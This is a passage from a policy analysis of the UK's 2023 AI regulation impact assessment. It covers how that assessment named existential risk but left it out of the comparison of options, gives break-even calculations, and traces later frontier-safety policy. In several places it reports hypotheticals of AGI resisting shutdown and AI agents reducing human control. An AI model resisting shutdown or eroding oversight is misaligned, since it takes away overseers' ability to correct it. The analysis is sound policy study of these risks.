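The Committee applied these final-stage tests to a technology bill less than three weeks before the white paper came out. The bill belonged to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which had been responsible for AI policy until February 2023. In its opinion on the *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), the Committee confirmed a net saving to business of £98.3m a year. It said the department had set out its assumptions, data and calculations clearly and separated direct from indirect effects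 in line with guidance. The opinion also includes the department's own figure for overall net present value, £4,721.0m, but no validated figure. In a final-stage opinion on Option 2, the Committee would likewise have tested the £29.7m yearly cost to business but not the −£351.1m net present social value.

Unsupported assumptions did not always affect the rating. The Committee's opinion on the *Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Bill* (2023) criticised assumptions that lacked evidence and graded the cost-benefit analysis "weak", but the bill's assessment failed because of its treatment of small businesses. The department responsible for the bill had not quantified the direct cost to business. The AI assessment did quantify this cost, and its unsupported inputs directly affected the figure, so the formal test would have covered them at final stage.

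### The reference number and the blank box

In 2018 the government stopped requiring departments to submit consultation-stage assessments to the Committee. In early 2023 departments could ask for a formal opinion, with a rating that the Committee would publish, or for informal advice, which had no rating and stayed private. The Committee received 27 formal consultation-stage submissions in 2017–18, one in 2021–22 and none in the year to March 2023, when it received 24 informal ones.

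The Committee had argued in its *Corporate report 2018 2020* (2020) that scrutiny at consultation stage should be compulsory rather than voluntary, because departments were submitting fewer than half of their assessments at that stage and ministers had often made the decision by the final stage.

The cover sheet of the AI assessment has a Regulatory Policy Committee reference, RPC-DCMS-5260(1), but the space for the Committee's opinion is blank. The Committee's *2023 DCMS RPC Opinions* lists only the data protection bill. The minutes of *RPC meeting 13 March 2023* and *RPC meeting 15 May 2023* don't mention the AI assessment either, but they deal mostly with general business and would not necessarily record an individual case.

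The reference number suggests that officials had sent the Committee something. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Casework Guide for External Stakeholders* required departments to quote a reference only when they submitted a revised assessment, which implies that the Committee issued the number after the first submission. The Committee received the assessment for the strikes bill, case 5259, on 2 February 2023. If the Committee numbered cases in order, it opened the AI case at about the same time. That would also explain why the reference contains the initials of DCMS, although the cover sheet names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

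The number does not show whether the Committee read, approved or criticised the published version. Any advice before publication was almost certainly informal, since the Committee recorded no formal consultation-stage submissions that year. Under the casework guide, the Committee would normally have returned to its informal points in a published opinion on the final-stage assessment. But the government has not introduced the legislation that would have required one, so any advice has stayed private.

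The Committee could also act uninvited by asking the Better Regulation Executive, the government unit in charge of the system, to call in an assessment. If the unit refused, the Committee could consider publishing an opinion on the version already public. It does not appear to have done this for AI.

The Committee gave departments no formal ratings for the 24 consultation-stage assessments it reviewed that year, but it published combined results. It marked 58% of the assessments red for rationale and options, 33% for identification of impacts and 29% for small businesses. It also graded 62% weak or very weak on wider impacts. The AI assessment may have been among the 24, but its results cannot be identified from the combined figures.

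### Whether a rating would have caught a missing risk

The department named existential risk as a reason to regulate AI and then left it out of the comparison of options. The final-stage rating used in 2023 would almost certainly not have reflected this omission, because leaving out a type of harm changes neither the direct cost to business nor the effect on small firms. A reviewer might have given the cost-benefit analysis or the section on wider impacts a lower grade, but the assessment could still have passed.

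A formal consultation-stage review would have been more likely to catch the omission of existential risk, because an assessment could fail on how it identified impacts. Even a reviewer with no expertise in AI who compared the department's list of problems with its list of impacts would have seen that existential risk appeared only in the first. But such a review required a formal submission, and no department made one that year.

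The government's new framework of September 2023 moved scrutiny earlier. The Regulatory Policy Committee now rates the rationale, the identification of options and the justification for the preferred way forward. The Committee (2025) applied these tests to a Home Office plan to require people to report child sexual abuse. It passed the rationale but rated the options red and told the Home Office to use more evidence, including evidence from the public inquiry behind the plan. Under the same test, a reviewer of the AI assessment could have asked why none of the options targeted the developers of the most capable models.

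The newer rating is therefore more likely to expose the gap, but is not guaranteed to. The Committee examines the case a department has made, and the AI assessment's three objectives were growth, public trust and global leadership. A reviewer could have found Option 2 well justified against all three without asking about catastrophes. The department also gave no estimate of catastrophic harm for a reviewer to challenge. If it had also left existential risk out of the rationale, the Committee would have had to identify the risk itself.

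The Committee was still at work in late 2026, posting on its blog on 24 November about departments that fail to review their regulations. The blog, which also hosts Gibson's *How the RPC produces its opinions* (2023), lists the Committee's sponsor as the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) covered 122 assessments and rated 80% of their regulatory scorecards, which summarise a measure's effects, as good or satisfactory. The department that wrote the AI assessment is unlikely to write the next one, because the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) announced in July that other departments would take over its functions.

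### The consultation's eight questions

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology summarised the 64 responses in Annex D of its reply to the consultation, published in February 2024. It gave most results as rough shares and did not say who gave which answer. Respondents chose to take part, so the shares do not measure opinion among businesses or the public.

| Question | Main result |
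|---|---|
| Does the rationale cover and evidence current and future harms? | More than half disagreed |
| Does trust drive demand for AI? | Over half agreed; around a quarter disagreed |
| Is there more evidence on business numbers and costs? | Mixed views on each estimate |
| Are the estimates for the central functions right? | A slight majority somewhat disagreed |
| Are there other ways to measure the objectives? | More than a third suggested some |
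| Would Options 1 and 2 lead to some systems being prohibited? | Over half agreed; around a quarter disagreed |
| Is the assessment of the options against the objectives right? | Just over a third agreed; a similar share disagreed |
| Is there other evidence for or against the analysis? | Almost half of written answers said the assessment underestimated AI's impacts |

#### Costs

The department had hoped the consultation would improve its inputs, but the responses on costs contained objections and almost no data. Annex D contains no new figure for any of the four cost inputs that the department had used without evidence, and some respondents thought nobody could make reliable estimates about AI.

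The wording of the questions was partly to blame. The department asked about familiarisation costs of £2.7m to £33.7m and compliance costs of £107m to £6.7bn. The lower figure in each pair is the estimate for Option 1 and the higher is for Option 3, although the pairs look like ranges of uncertainty. A respondent who thought £6.7bn too high for EU-style rules and £107m too low for voluntary principles had no clear way to answer. Some replied that compliance costs should be as low as possible, which is a view about policy and does not help to estimate them.

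The most useful objection concerned the numbers of businesses the department had asked about: 431,671 that adopt AI and 3,170 that supply it. Respondents said the first number was too low and could change quickly, because adding AI to a product is easy. They also said the line between adopting and supplying was somewhat artificial. For example, a shop that adds a chatbot built on another company's model to its website could count as either an adopter or a supplier.

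The department's model is very sensitive to how businesses are divided between AI businesses and AI adopters. Under Option 2, its 2023 figures imply an average compliance cost of about £22 for an AI-adopting business and £1,150 for an AI business. If 1% of the adopters were actually AI businesses, with the same average cost as existing ones, the year's total compliance cost would rise from £16.7m to about £23m.

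A couple of respondents said the familiarisation estimates were too low, and some mentioned training, for example in how to avoid relying too heavily on a machine's answers, which the department had already acknowledged leaving out. The department also asked whether adopters would face lower costs than suppliers, but Annex D's summary of the answers is confused. According to Annex D, the respondents who disagreed argued that adopters would have lower costs, which is what the department had assumed. They probably argued the reverse, since the reason given is that users can face rising costs.

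Most of those who questioned the cost of the central functions thought it too high. The department assumed 50 staff, which works out at about £5.8m a year. Some respondents suggested that the teams could save money by using AI. Others thought 50 staff too few for such a fast-growing technology, or expected demand from private companies to push up the teams' costs.

#### Trust and prohibited systems

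Respondents generally agreed that trust affects demand for AI. This supports the department's assumption that its only monetised benefit is positive, but not its estimate of the size, because respondents were not asked how much regulation raises trust or how much more people then spend. Those who disagreed said that firms buy AI to make money or because the technology has improved, and two mentioned companies' fear of missing out. Even if they were right and the benefit was zero, Option 2's net cost would rise only from £351.1m to £387.0m.

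The department counted £48.4m of lost profit under Options 1 and 2 because it assumed that closer scrutiny would stop some AI systems. Of the respondents who explained their answers about prohibited systems, a third said that some systems threatened society and ought to be prohibited, so they saw prohibition as a benefit of regulation. The department estimated the value of the lost profit but not of the harm avoided, so each system that regulators stopped made Option 2 look worse in the totals, however dangerous the system was.

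Other respondents doubted that either option would stop anything. The department put this down to different understandings of how strict the proposed regime would be. This matters because the consultation was about the regime's effects, and people who disagree about what a policy does cannot usefully check estimates of its cost.

#### Harms and omitted risks

Nearly half of respondents said that the rationale did not deal adequately with every risk. Many of them pointed to unexpected harms or to existential and systemic risks, but the department grouped these together, so the number who raised existential risk is unknown. The assessment did mention existential risk, but did not analyse it.

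Over a quarter wanted the department to study risks and opportunities sector by sector, including effects on jobs. One respondent raised human rights, and another called for measures to reduce risk before developers release a system. But a few warned that too much regulation would stifle innovation.

The written answers to the last question were harsher. Almost half said that AI's effects would be much larger and more harmful than the assessment and the white paper implied, and just under a third urged the government to act quickly. If AI causes more harm than the department supposed, how well each option prevents harm matters more in choosing between them, though neither group's view shows that the department chose the wrong option.

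Several respondents proposed better measures of success, such as the number of AI incidents that people report and regulators investigate. Incident counts would track harm more directly than the share of the public who feel positive about AI, which was one of the department's metrics. But a rise in incident counts may only mean that people have become better at reporting.

### The government's reply

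Annex D summarises the responses without answering them, and in it the department neither defends its figures nor promises to revise them. In the main part of its response, the department promised targeted consultations on a register of AI risks across the economy and on its plan for assessing the framework. These could have produced some of the evidence on harm that respondents had asked for. The government also made a case for future binding requirements on the few developers of highly capable general-purpose AI. None of the four options had included such requirements.

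### Criticism outside the consultation

Most published criticism addressed the white paper, and little of it dealt with the assessment's calculations. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal academic who worked on a response to the consultation, also criticised the assessment, though not in detail. He wrote in a blog post that the white paper and the assessment "primarily amount to doing nothing and maintaining the status quo".

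This criticism is too strong for Option 2 as a whole, because the department expected businesses to spend £201.9m on compliance under that option over ten years. It is much fairer when applied to the regime the government planned to launch, which imposed no new duties and which the department had not costed separately.

Sanchez-Graells also described confusion about the consultation's purpose. While he and his colleagues were preparing their response, reports and a tweet from the prime minister made them wonder whether the government was already abandoning the white paper's approach. The Royal Statistical Society was more sympathetic in its *RSS response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology white paper* (2023), dated 21 June. It thought government policy broadly well-intentioned and heading in the right direction, but also observed that events had overtaken parts of the white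 paper.

In its response, the government gave a general answer to the criticism that it was doing too little. It argued that combining principles shared by all sectors with voluntary measures by developers was right for the time because this let policy keep pace with rapid and uncertain advances. It accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, but said that acting before the risks were properly understood could sacrifice some of AI's benefits and leave the UK unable to adapt quickly. The department had made the same argument for starting with light regulation in March 2023, and the government added no new estimates of what waiting might cost.

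## How catastrophic risk was named but not appraised

Some consultees raised existential risk, which the assessment already covered under externalities. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave externalities seven of the assessment's 285 numbered paragraphs, and four of those deal mainly with artificial general intelligence (AGI).

### The argument for acting

The department separated the effects of AI already in use, such as manipulation, wider inequality and AI in warfare, from the effects that AGI might one day have on people who neither built nor used it. It defined existential risk as a risk that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, a definition it took from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

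It described two ways this could happen. Someone could program an AGI to do something devastating, or give it a useful goal that it then pursued by destructive means, such as using up resources, damaging the environment or resisting shutdown because that would stop it finishing the task. Researchers call the mismatch between what people want and what a system does the "alignment problem".

Such a catastrophe counts as an externality because the developer would bear only a small part of the loss. Suppose a company expects to earn £1bn from a system that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing £100tn of damage. The expected damage is £10bn, so society should expect a net loss from the system's release. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so it may still expect to profit.

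The department wrote that many experts expected AGI at some point but that forecasts of the date varied widely, and it did not claim that AGI was close. It added that AGI could also bring great benefits to future generations. It concluded that it was "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate these risks, a modest conclusion that calls for preparation rather than immediate rules on developers. The department could have compared the options by how much of that capacity each would build, but it did not.

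### Where the risk drops out

The cover sheet, the page ministers were most likely to read, mentions negative externalities but not existential risk. The harms it lists are damage to physical and mental health, bias and discrimination, and infringements of privacy and individual rights.

The longer list of current and future harms also omits existential risk. It includes deepfakes, pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, and TikTok's recommendations. The department wrote that new risks would continue to emerge but did not connect this with AGI. It came closest to discussing large-scale danger in a passage on the UK's competitiveness, where it said that regulation should not weaken the country's ability to counter threats from others' use of AI. It also mentioned international efforts to prevent an escalation in AI weapons.

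The tables of costs and benefits have rows for government, businesses and consumers, but none for "impacted third parties" or for the future generations who might gain or lose from AGI. Earlier in the document, the department defined impacted third parties as people and companies affected by AI systems they neither use nor supply, and wrote that existential harm would fall on them.

The low, medium and high ratings for reducing harm to consumers could in principle include existential risk. But the department did not mention AGI when it explained them, and its worked example of harm was workplace discrimination.

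The department did consider what might happen after "a serious negative event involving AI", but only the effect on sales. It expected boycotts and a lasting loss of public acceptance to reduce demand for AI products. This was part of its argument that regulation would increase AI businesses' profits.

New AI risks also appear in a table of risks to the analysis, where the listed consequences are that the regulatory approach might need updating and that the analysis could become outdated. The sensitivity tests vary costs and trust but not harm. Only one of the nine measures of success, a survey of citizens' experience of harm, concerns harm directly. Such a survey can track common harms but cannot detect a change in the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened.

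The department dealt more openly with other effects it could not quantify. It gave four paragraphs to employment, concluded that AI's overall effect on jobs was unclear, and said it did not expect the effect to differ materially between the options. It also discussed carbon emissions and explained why it could not estimate them. A similar paragraph on existential risk would have been enough at consultation stage. The department could have said, for example, that it did not know whether any option would change the risk, or that only the options with central functions would help the government prepare.

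### Foundation models in the assessment

The department discussed the risks of foundation models while explaining why it would not exempt medium-sized businesses. It wrote that these risks could spread through many products. Its two examples were false information and sexist and racist bias. For both, it cited a 2022 article about the strange things ChatGPT and similar systems say.

The section on the environment also mentions foundation models, in discussing emissions. The department noted that the largest AI models had grown about 100,000-fold between 2018 and 2022, and that most of the very large ones were language models, which were becoming more important because of recent breakthroughs. One estimate put the emissions from training a large language model at about 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide, but researchers at Google thought this was at least 100 times too high.

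The department knew that models were growing very quickly. It had also written, in its paragraphs on AGI, that AI systems were becoming more general and that this could introduce the alignment problem. But it did not ask whether the growth of language models made AGI more likely or brought it closer. That question was hard to answer in March 2023, but it was directly relevant to how urgent the risk was.

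### What the white paper added

In the white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned a central risk function that would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, including existential risks from AGI and biosecurity risks from AI. The function would draw on experts from industry, universities and civil society, including computer scientists with a deep understanding of AI. The department also wanted to learn from fields with more experience of managing risk, for example by studying how they record failures and near misses.

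In the same passage, the department warned that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk". This is sensible for most products, because banning everything that might cause harm would also prevent much good. The department did not say how much existential risk would be tolerable, or who would decide. Its box of illustrative risks listed more familiar dangers, such as deepfake pornography, biased lending, disinformation and cyberattacks.

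The white paper had a section on foundation models. The department acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how these models worked, what risks they posed and even what they could do. A defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. Large language models were also unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, which is a serious problem for a framework that relies on existing regulators.

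The department nevertheless thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, because this could stifle innovation and slow the adoption of AI. It also argued that giving developers too much responsibility for how other companies used their models would hamper innovation. Instead, it promised to make large language models a core focus of its monitoring.

Its one specific suggestion was that the government could monitor the computing power used to train language models, which is easier to measure than data or talent, and that developers might have a legal duty to report models above a certain size. The department noted that such monitoring would become less useful if open-source development spread. It asked consultees about measuring computing power, but none of the four options included a reporting duty.

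The cost of a duty to report large models would have been easy to estimate roughly. Suppose ten developers each had two models large enough to report, and reporting each model cost as much as full compliance with the EU draft's high-risk rules, which the department put at £36,981 a year. The total would be about £740,000 a year, far less than the cost of any of the three regulatory options. Proper safety testing of the largest models could cost much more than reporting them.

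The white paper went further than the impact assessment on both existential risk and foundation models, but it largely treated them separately. It linked existential risk to artificial general intelligence, and discussed foundation models mainly in terms of false information, liability and supply chains. It came closest to connecting the two when it said that developers were exploring ways to build "alignment theory" into their models.

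### Possible reasons for the omission

The department never explained why existential risk played no part in the comparison of options, but the documents offer some evidence for several possible reasons.

Timing may explain why officials wrote so little about foundation models. Most of the sources cited in the assessment date from 2022 or earlier, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, less than four months before the date on the assessment. Timing does not explain why officials named existential risk without appraising it, because the department had already cited works on that subject from 2015 and 2020.

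A better explanation is that the department appraised AI mainly as a product that people buy and use. It placed harm reduction under public trust in its objectives and under consumers in its table of benefits. This approach suits a chatbot that gives bad advice, since the customer suffers the harm and may stop using the product, but not a disaster that could kill people who have never used AI. The consumer focus is plain from the tables, but it is an inference that this focus caused the omission.

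The ten-year appraisal period may also have mattered. The department said it chose ten years because AI was changing quickly and because of Treasury guidance. If officials thought AGI was more than ten years away, they may have expected the options to make no difference within the period. But the department had written that forecasts varied widely, which leaves some chance of AGI within ten years. Any expertise the government built in that time would also remain useful afterwards.

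Experts disagreed about the probability of an existential catastrophe, and even more about how far British regulation might reduce it. This was a strong reason not to publish an estimate, but the department could still have discussed the risk in its written comparison, where it discussed many other effects without estimating them.

It seems less likely that the department deliberately excluded existential risk, because it listed exclusions in both the assessment and the white paper, and existential risk is on neither list. In the assessment, it excluded changes to data protection law, product safety rules and the screening of investments for national security. In the white paper, it excluded access to data, computing capacity and sustainability, among other issues.

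### What the Treasury's guidance asks for

In the 2022 edition of the Green Book, which applied at the time, HM Treasury told officials to match their effort on an appraisal to the costs, benefits and risks for society. A short treatment was reasonable for a consultation document about a regime that placed no new duties on businesses. But existential risk was by far the largest possible loss the department had named, so the same rule was a reason to give it at least a few sentences in the comparison.

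The switching values that the Treasury wanted officials to calculate are particularly useful for unlikely disasters, because people who disagree about the probability can still agree on the threshold and then argue about whether a policy would reach it.

HM Treasury has long recognised in its guidance that some losses are permanent. The 2003 edition had a separate heading for "Irreversible risk" in its annex on risk and uncertainty. *The Green Book* (2026), which replaced the 2022 edition, still requires officials to consider risk, uncertainty and effects they cannot monetise when they judge value for money, and it keeps a section on switching values. Officials writing an assessment today would therefore face much the same expectation.

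#### Catastrophe in the discount rate

The department included a form of catastrophic risk in its calculations without saying so, through the standard 3.5% discount rate. *Actuarial reflections on the Green Book* breaks this rate into 0.5% for people's preference for having things sooner, 1.0% for catastrophic risk, and 2.0% because people are likely to be richer in future.

"Catastrophic risk" has a broader meaning here than in debates about AI. *A formula for success* (2020), a paper on the discount rate by the consultancy Oxera, describes it as the probability that society will "fail to survive" a given year, with meteorites as one example. The actuarial slides also include unforeseen changes in politics, the economy and technology that could make a project fail. The 1.0% is therefore not an estimate of humanity's annual chance of extinction.

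This allowance makes future costs and benefits count for less, because something might happen before they arrive. Without it, the discount rate would be 2.5%, and £100 due in nine years would count as about £80 instead of £73. If the sum is the same every year of the department's ten-year period, the allowance lowers the total by about 4%.

The assessment used the same discount rate for every option, so the rate's allowance for catastrophic risk could not show whether any option made catastrophe less likely. Using one rate is reasonable for most policies because they do not affect the risk; a new road, for example, does not change the chance of a meteorite strike. It works less well for AI regulation if, as the department had argued, AI is a possible cause of catastrophe. HM Treasury's *Green Book discount rate review 2026* (2026) arose from wider concerns about discounting that several stakeholders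 had raised in 2025. But changing the discount rate would not fill this gap, because a policy's effect on the risk has to be counted as a benefit.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation illustrates how small a reduction in extinction risk could be and still matter. Neither the department nor the Treasury made this calculation.

UK officials value a prevented death at roughly £2m when they appraise measures such as road safety schemes. The UK has about 67 million people, so the loss of everyone would be worth

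67 million × £2m = £134tn.

Option 3's net cost over ten years was £7.16bn higher than Option 2's. Dividing this by the loss gives

£7.16bn ÷ £134tn ≈ 0.000053, or about 1 in 19,000.

If Option 3 lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 19,000 more than Option 2 did, that benefit alone would cover its extra cost. In the other comparisons, a smaller reduction would be enough.

| Comparison | Extra net cost over ten years | Reduction in extinction risk needed to cover it |
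|---|---|---|
| Option 2 instead of Option 1 | £183.5m | 1 in 730,000 |
| Option 2 instead of doing nothing | £351.1m | 1 in 380,000 |
| Option 3 instead of Option 2 | £7,159.0m | 1 in 19,000 |

Whether a reduction of 1 in 19,000 is large depends on the initial risk. If AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction over the decade, Option 3 would have to remove about 5% of that risk to cover its extra cost. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, Option 3 would not cover that cost even if it removed all of the risk. Much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk from AI is about which of these estimates is closer to the truth.

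The result also depends on the size of the disaster. An AI-related disaster that killed 100,000 people in the UK would cost £200bn at the same value per life. Option 3 would then have to lower the chance of such a disaster by far more to cover its extra cost, by 3.6 percentage points (about 1 in 28).

#### Why it does not vindicate Option 3

Nothing in the assessment shows that Option 3 would reduce extinction risk by 1 in 19,000, or at all. Its rules came from an EU draft that regulated particular uses of AI and placed no special duties on developers of general-purpose models. The high-risk rules covered products such as exam-marking systems and toys, and a company could have trained a very dangerous model without selling any of them. Many leading developers were also outside the UK. British rules could have restricted what they sold in the country but would have had much less influence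 over what they built elsewhere.

Option 3 might have increased the risk, by driving careful developers away or leaving the new regulator too busy with paperwork to study the most capable models. By the same arithmetic, an increase of 1 in 19,000 would add another £7.16bn to its cost.

The value of £2m per life is also a poor fit, because it reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. If people will pay £20 to lower their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, the value of preventing one death is £20 × 100,000 = £2m. A reduction of 1 in 19,000 is still fairly small for each person, and at this rate it would be worth about £107 to them. But the figure comes from risks such as road accidents, which kill people separately and leave society intact. Extinction would also kill everyone outside the UK and prevent future generations from existing. The calculation leaves out all these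 losses, so £134tn is probably too low for anyone who cares about them.

Any policy can pass a test like this if its supporters need only assert that it reduces extinction risk by a tiny amount, so they should have to explain how it would do so. A law requiring developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities would address that risk more directly than Option 3, and would probably cost much less because it would cover so few companies. Its supporters would still need evidence that the tests worked and that someone could act on the results.

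### When starting light is not safe

The argument for starting with light regulation depends on the government being able to observe a problem and then correct it. If the harm is sudden or irreversible, the correction may come too late. The department accepted some delay between a new risk and a new law, but did not distinguish harms that build up slowly from harms that happen once.

Whether delay is acceptable depends on what stricter rules would prevent and on how much warning the government would get. Each year of waiting saves money if

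yearly saving > yearly chance of a catastrophe that stricter rules would prevent × chance of no timely warning × loss.

Choosing Option 2 instead of Option 3 saved about £832m a year. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of £134tn and come without warning, waiting would be worthwhile only if stricter rules would lower its yearly chance by less than about 1 in 160,000. If there were a 90% chance of a timely warning, and the government would act on it, the threshold would rise to about 1 in 16,000. Good monitoring could therefore make it reasonable to wait when the risk is ten times as large. The thresholds rely on the same doubtful value of life, but the tenfold increase does not.

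A warning must come early enough for officials to understand the problem, ministers to pass a law and developers to comply. If that takes two years, a sign that appears one year before the disaster is of little use. The department planned to gather information from regulators' reports, feedback from businesses, consumer surveys, rights groups and the government's own analysis, and to review the framework two or three years after it began. These arrangements suit problems such as biased recruitment or misleading advertising, which produce many cases over time.

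Detecting dangerous abilities in a new model requires evidence from sources other than consumer surveys. The department's example is an AGI that refuses to be turned off. A developer might see early signs of this in a laboratory test, long before consumers could report it in a survey. Officials would learn of these signs only if they ran such tests or the developer told them, and Option 2 gave regulators no new power to demand information. The government later set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

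Some decisions, such as publishing an open-source model, become irreversible well before any disaster. Anyone can copy the model once it is published, and no later law can recall every copy. If it turns out to help people make biological weapons, the best time to act was before its release. The department acknowledged that open-source models could cause harm without adequate safeguards, but its argument for adapting the rules later did not address this problem.

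This objection supports choosing a few precautions that have to be in place before the harm occurs, such as testing and reporting, and treating them separately from rules that can safely wait. It does not mean that the government should have adopted the strictest rules available in 2023. Delaying a useful technology has drawbacks too, including losing the benefits to future generations that the department mentioned. Rules written before anyone understood the danger might also have targeted the wrong thing.

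### Replies in the department's defence

The department gave a money value to only one of its six benefits and preferred Option 2 largely because of the others, so it could fairly say that leaving an effect out of the totals is different from ignoring it. But it also left existential risk out of the effects it described and rated, so a minister who read the comparison would not have known that this risk was part of the case for regulating AI.

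The department could also reply that invented probabilities mislead people, which is a serious concern. With a loss of £134tn, changing the assumed reduction in risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 raises the benefit from £134m to £13.4bn. No evidence available in 2023 could have settled which figure was right, so anyone could have chosen one that gave the answer they wanted. The department did use unsupported figures for other inputs, but an error in those would not have changed the result under Option 2 by billions of pounds. Publishing a threshold avoids much of this problem, because it shows what someone would have to believe without claiming that it is true, and a written description would have avoided it entirely.

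The department's best defence is that the white paper explicitly included existential risk in central monitoring, which fits the assessment's conclusion that the government should build its capacity. But the permanent central functions would not be ready at launch, and the 50 staff assumed for them had many other jobs, including supporting sandboxes and educating the public. If the staff found a serious danger outside regulators' existing powers, ministers would have to ask Parliament for a new law.

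Citing central monitoring as a benefit would also have strengthened the department's case for its preferred option. Option 1 had no central functions, so nobody would have been responsible for monitoring existential risk across the economy. The department counted the cost of the central teams but did not mention this monitoring when it compared the benefits of the two options.

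## How frontier AI safety was handled after the assessment

Within a month of the white paper, the government began to address catastrophic risk separately, by funding research on the most capable models. On 24 April 2023 ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100m. They modelled it on the taskforce that had secured the UK's Covid-19 vaccines, and its job was at first partly commercial, helping Britain build and adopt foundation models. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly criticised the race to build AGI, became its chair in June. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its main work was assessing the risks of the most capable models.

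### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

In October 2023 the government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, which covered much of what the assessment had mentioned and then dropped. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later summarised its main points, which were that AI could help less skilled attackers do more damage and that the growing autonomy of advanced systems could bring new risks. Some experts feared that people would hand over too many important decisions, or that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, would actively reduce human control. The white paper had discussed AGI and language models largely separately, but the new paper discussed loss of control alongside the models that companies were already building. It predicted that those models would keep improving as developers used more computing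 power, more data and better algorithms.

The government published the paper for a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a shared responsibility for managing the risks of frontier AI but created no legal duties. Before the summit, the technology secretary had asked seven leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. At the summit, some countries and companies also agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before and after release.

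In the UK, frontier AI safety work went to the AI Safety Institute, which replaced the Taskforce in November 2023. Its job was to test advanced models, carry out safety research, and share information with other governments, companies and the public. The department doubted that the available tests could justify declaring any model safe, so it did not expect the Institute to do so. If the Institute found a dangerous ability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the government's risk teams and regulators. The Institute was "not a regulator" and could not block a model's release.

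In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its new remit concentrated on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and ministers said it would not focus on bias. This reversed the emphasis of the March 2023 impact assessment, which used workplace discrimination as its worked example of harm and left catastrophe out of its comparison of options.

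### Spending and regulation follow different rules

The Taskforce's starting budget of £100m was about three-quarters of the assessment's £131.6m estimate for Option 2's total cost to government over ten years. The sums are not strictly comparable, because the £131.6m is a discounted total covering 61 regulators and a central body rather than one team. The £100m would have paid for about eight years of Option 2's running costs at their initial rate of £12.2m a year.

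The Institute can test a company's unreleased model only with the company's consent, and a developer that refuses breaks no law. The government's rules for impact assessments concentrate on costs to business because firms have to comply with regulation. A voluntary arrangement counts as zero on the main business measure, however many hours a developer's engineers spend helping the testers, and the Regulatory Policy Committee has nothing to rate.

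Departments appraise public spending separately, through a business case under the Treasury's Green Book. The business case has strategic, economic, commercial, financial and management parts. The economic part compares the social value of different options, so it is the natural place to weigh a fall in catastrophic risk against £100m of spending.

The arithmetic would have been short. A disaster that killed 100,000 people in the UK would cost £200bn at the usual value of a life, so the Taskforce would have covered its initial budget if it lowered the chance of one by

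£100m ÷ £200bn = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Testing reduces risk only if a developer changes its model in response to the results or a minister intervenes. The £100m came with no power to make either of them act.

### What the government decided in February 2024

In its reply to the consultation, the department put off one part of Option 2, the statutory duty, and went ahead with the other, the central functions.

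Most respondents had supported the duty, though nearly a quarter said that regulators would need more resources to carry it out. About a third wanted further targeted legislation, and many of them suggested wider powers for regulators, including powers to investigate. The department replied that it still expected to introduce the duty, but only after a period without it and if it proved necessary and effective. It would base its decision partly on regulators' own plans, and it asked 14 bodies, including the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England, to publish theirs by 30 April 2024. The assessment had assumed that 61 regulators would take part.

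The central functions were further along. The department had recruited data scientists, engineers, economists and lawyers to monitor risks across the economy, and it planned to set up a steering committee of officials and regulators by that spring. It dropped the white paper's proposal for a pool of AI experts shared between regulators. Most respondents liked the proposal, but regulators said they needed tools and skills specific to their fields, so the department offered them £10m instead. On the assessment's assumptions, the extra regulatory staff needed without the duty would cost about £2.1m a year, so £10m was generous for the regime that had begun. The £10m was part of a package of over £100m, which was mostly for research and separate from the Taskforce's money.

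#### The argument for binding duties on developers

The department also made a case for legal requirements on the few companies that develop highly capable general-purpose AI, a measure that none of the four options had included. The white paper had already said that such models fit no single regulator's remit. The department now added that many regulators struggle to enforce existing rules against their developers.

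A hypothetical case showed how the law can fail to hold an AI developer responsible. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The model was trained on biased hiring records, and the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm responsible, although it may have had no way to find the fault. The foreign developer was best placed to prevent the harm but would have little legal reason to do so.

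The department thought voluntary commitments were useful but fragile. Companies were competing to release more capable models, and their commercial interests might not match the public's. Voluntary arrangements would also become harder to manage if more firms developed frontier models.

The department proposed to identify the relevant developers by how much computing power they used to train a model and how the model performed on tests in risky areas. The thresholds would change as the technology advanced. Possible duties included disclosing information about training data, managing risks and meeting corporate governance standards. The department also saw growing agreement that governments should explore pre-release testing and risk assessment for the most powerful models, including open ones.

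The duties were a far better match for catastrophic risk than Option 3, because they were aimed at the companies that could create the danger. But the February 2024 chapter that makes the case for them does not estimate their costs or benefits, so readers cannot tell even roughly how much businesses would pay each year. In March 2023 the department had costed a detailed regime that it did not want, but it did not cost this narrower one, which it thought every country would eventually need.

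#### The final assessment and the promised review

A final-stage impact assessment would have accompanied a bill to create the statutory duty. No government has introduced that bill, so officials have not had to replace the consultation-stage figures.

The department had also promised to review the framework two or three years after it began. The review was due between March 2025 and March 2026 if the framework began with the white paper, or between February 2026 and February 2027 if it began with the February 2024 response. The department planned to consult in spring 2024 on how it would judge the framework, including which data to collect, and a general election followed that July.

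### From a promised bill to an amendment

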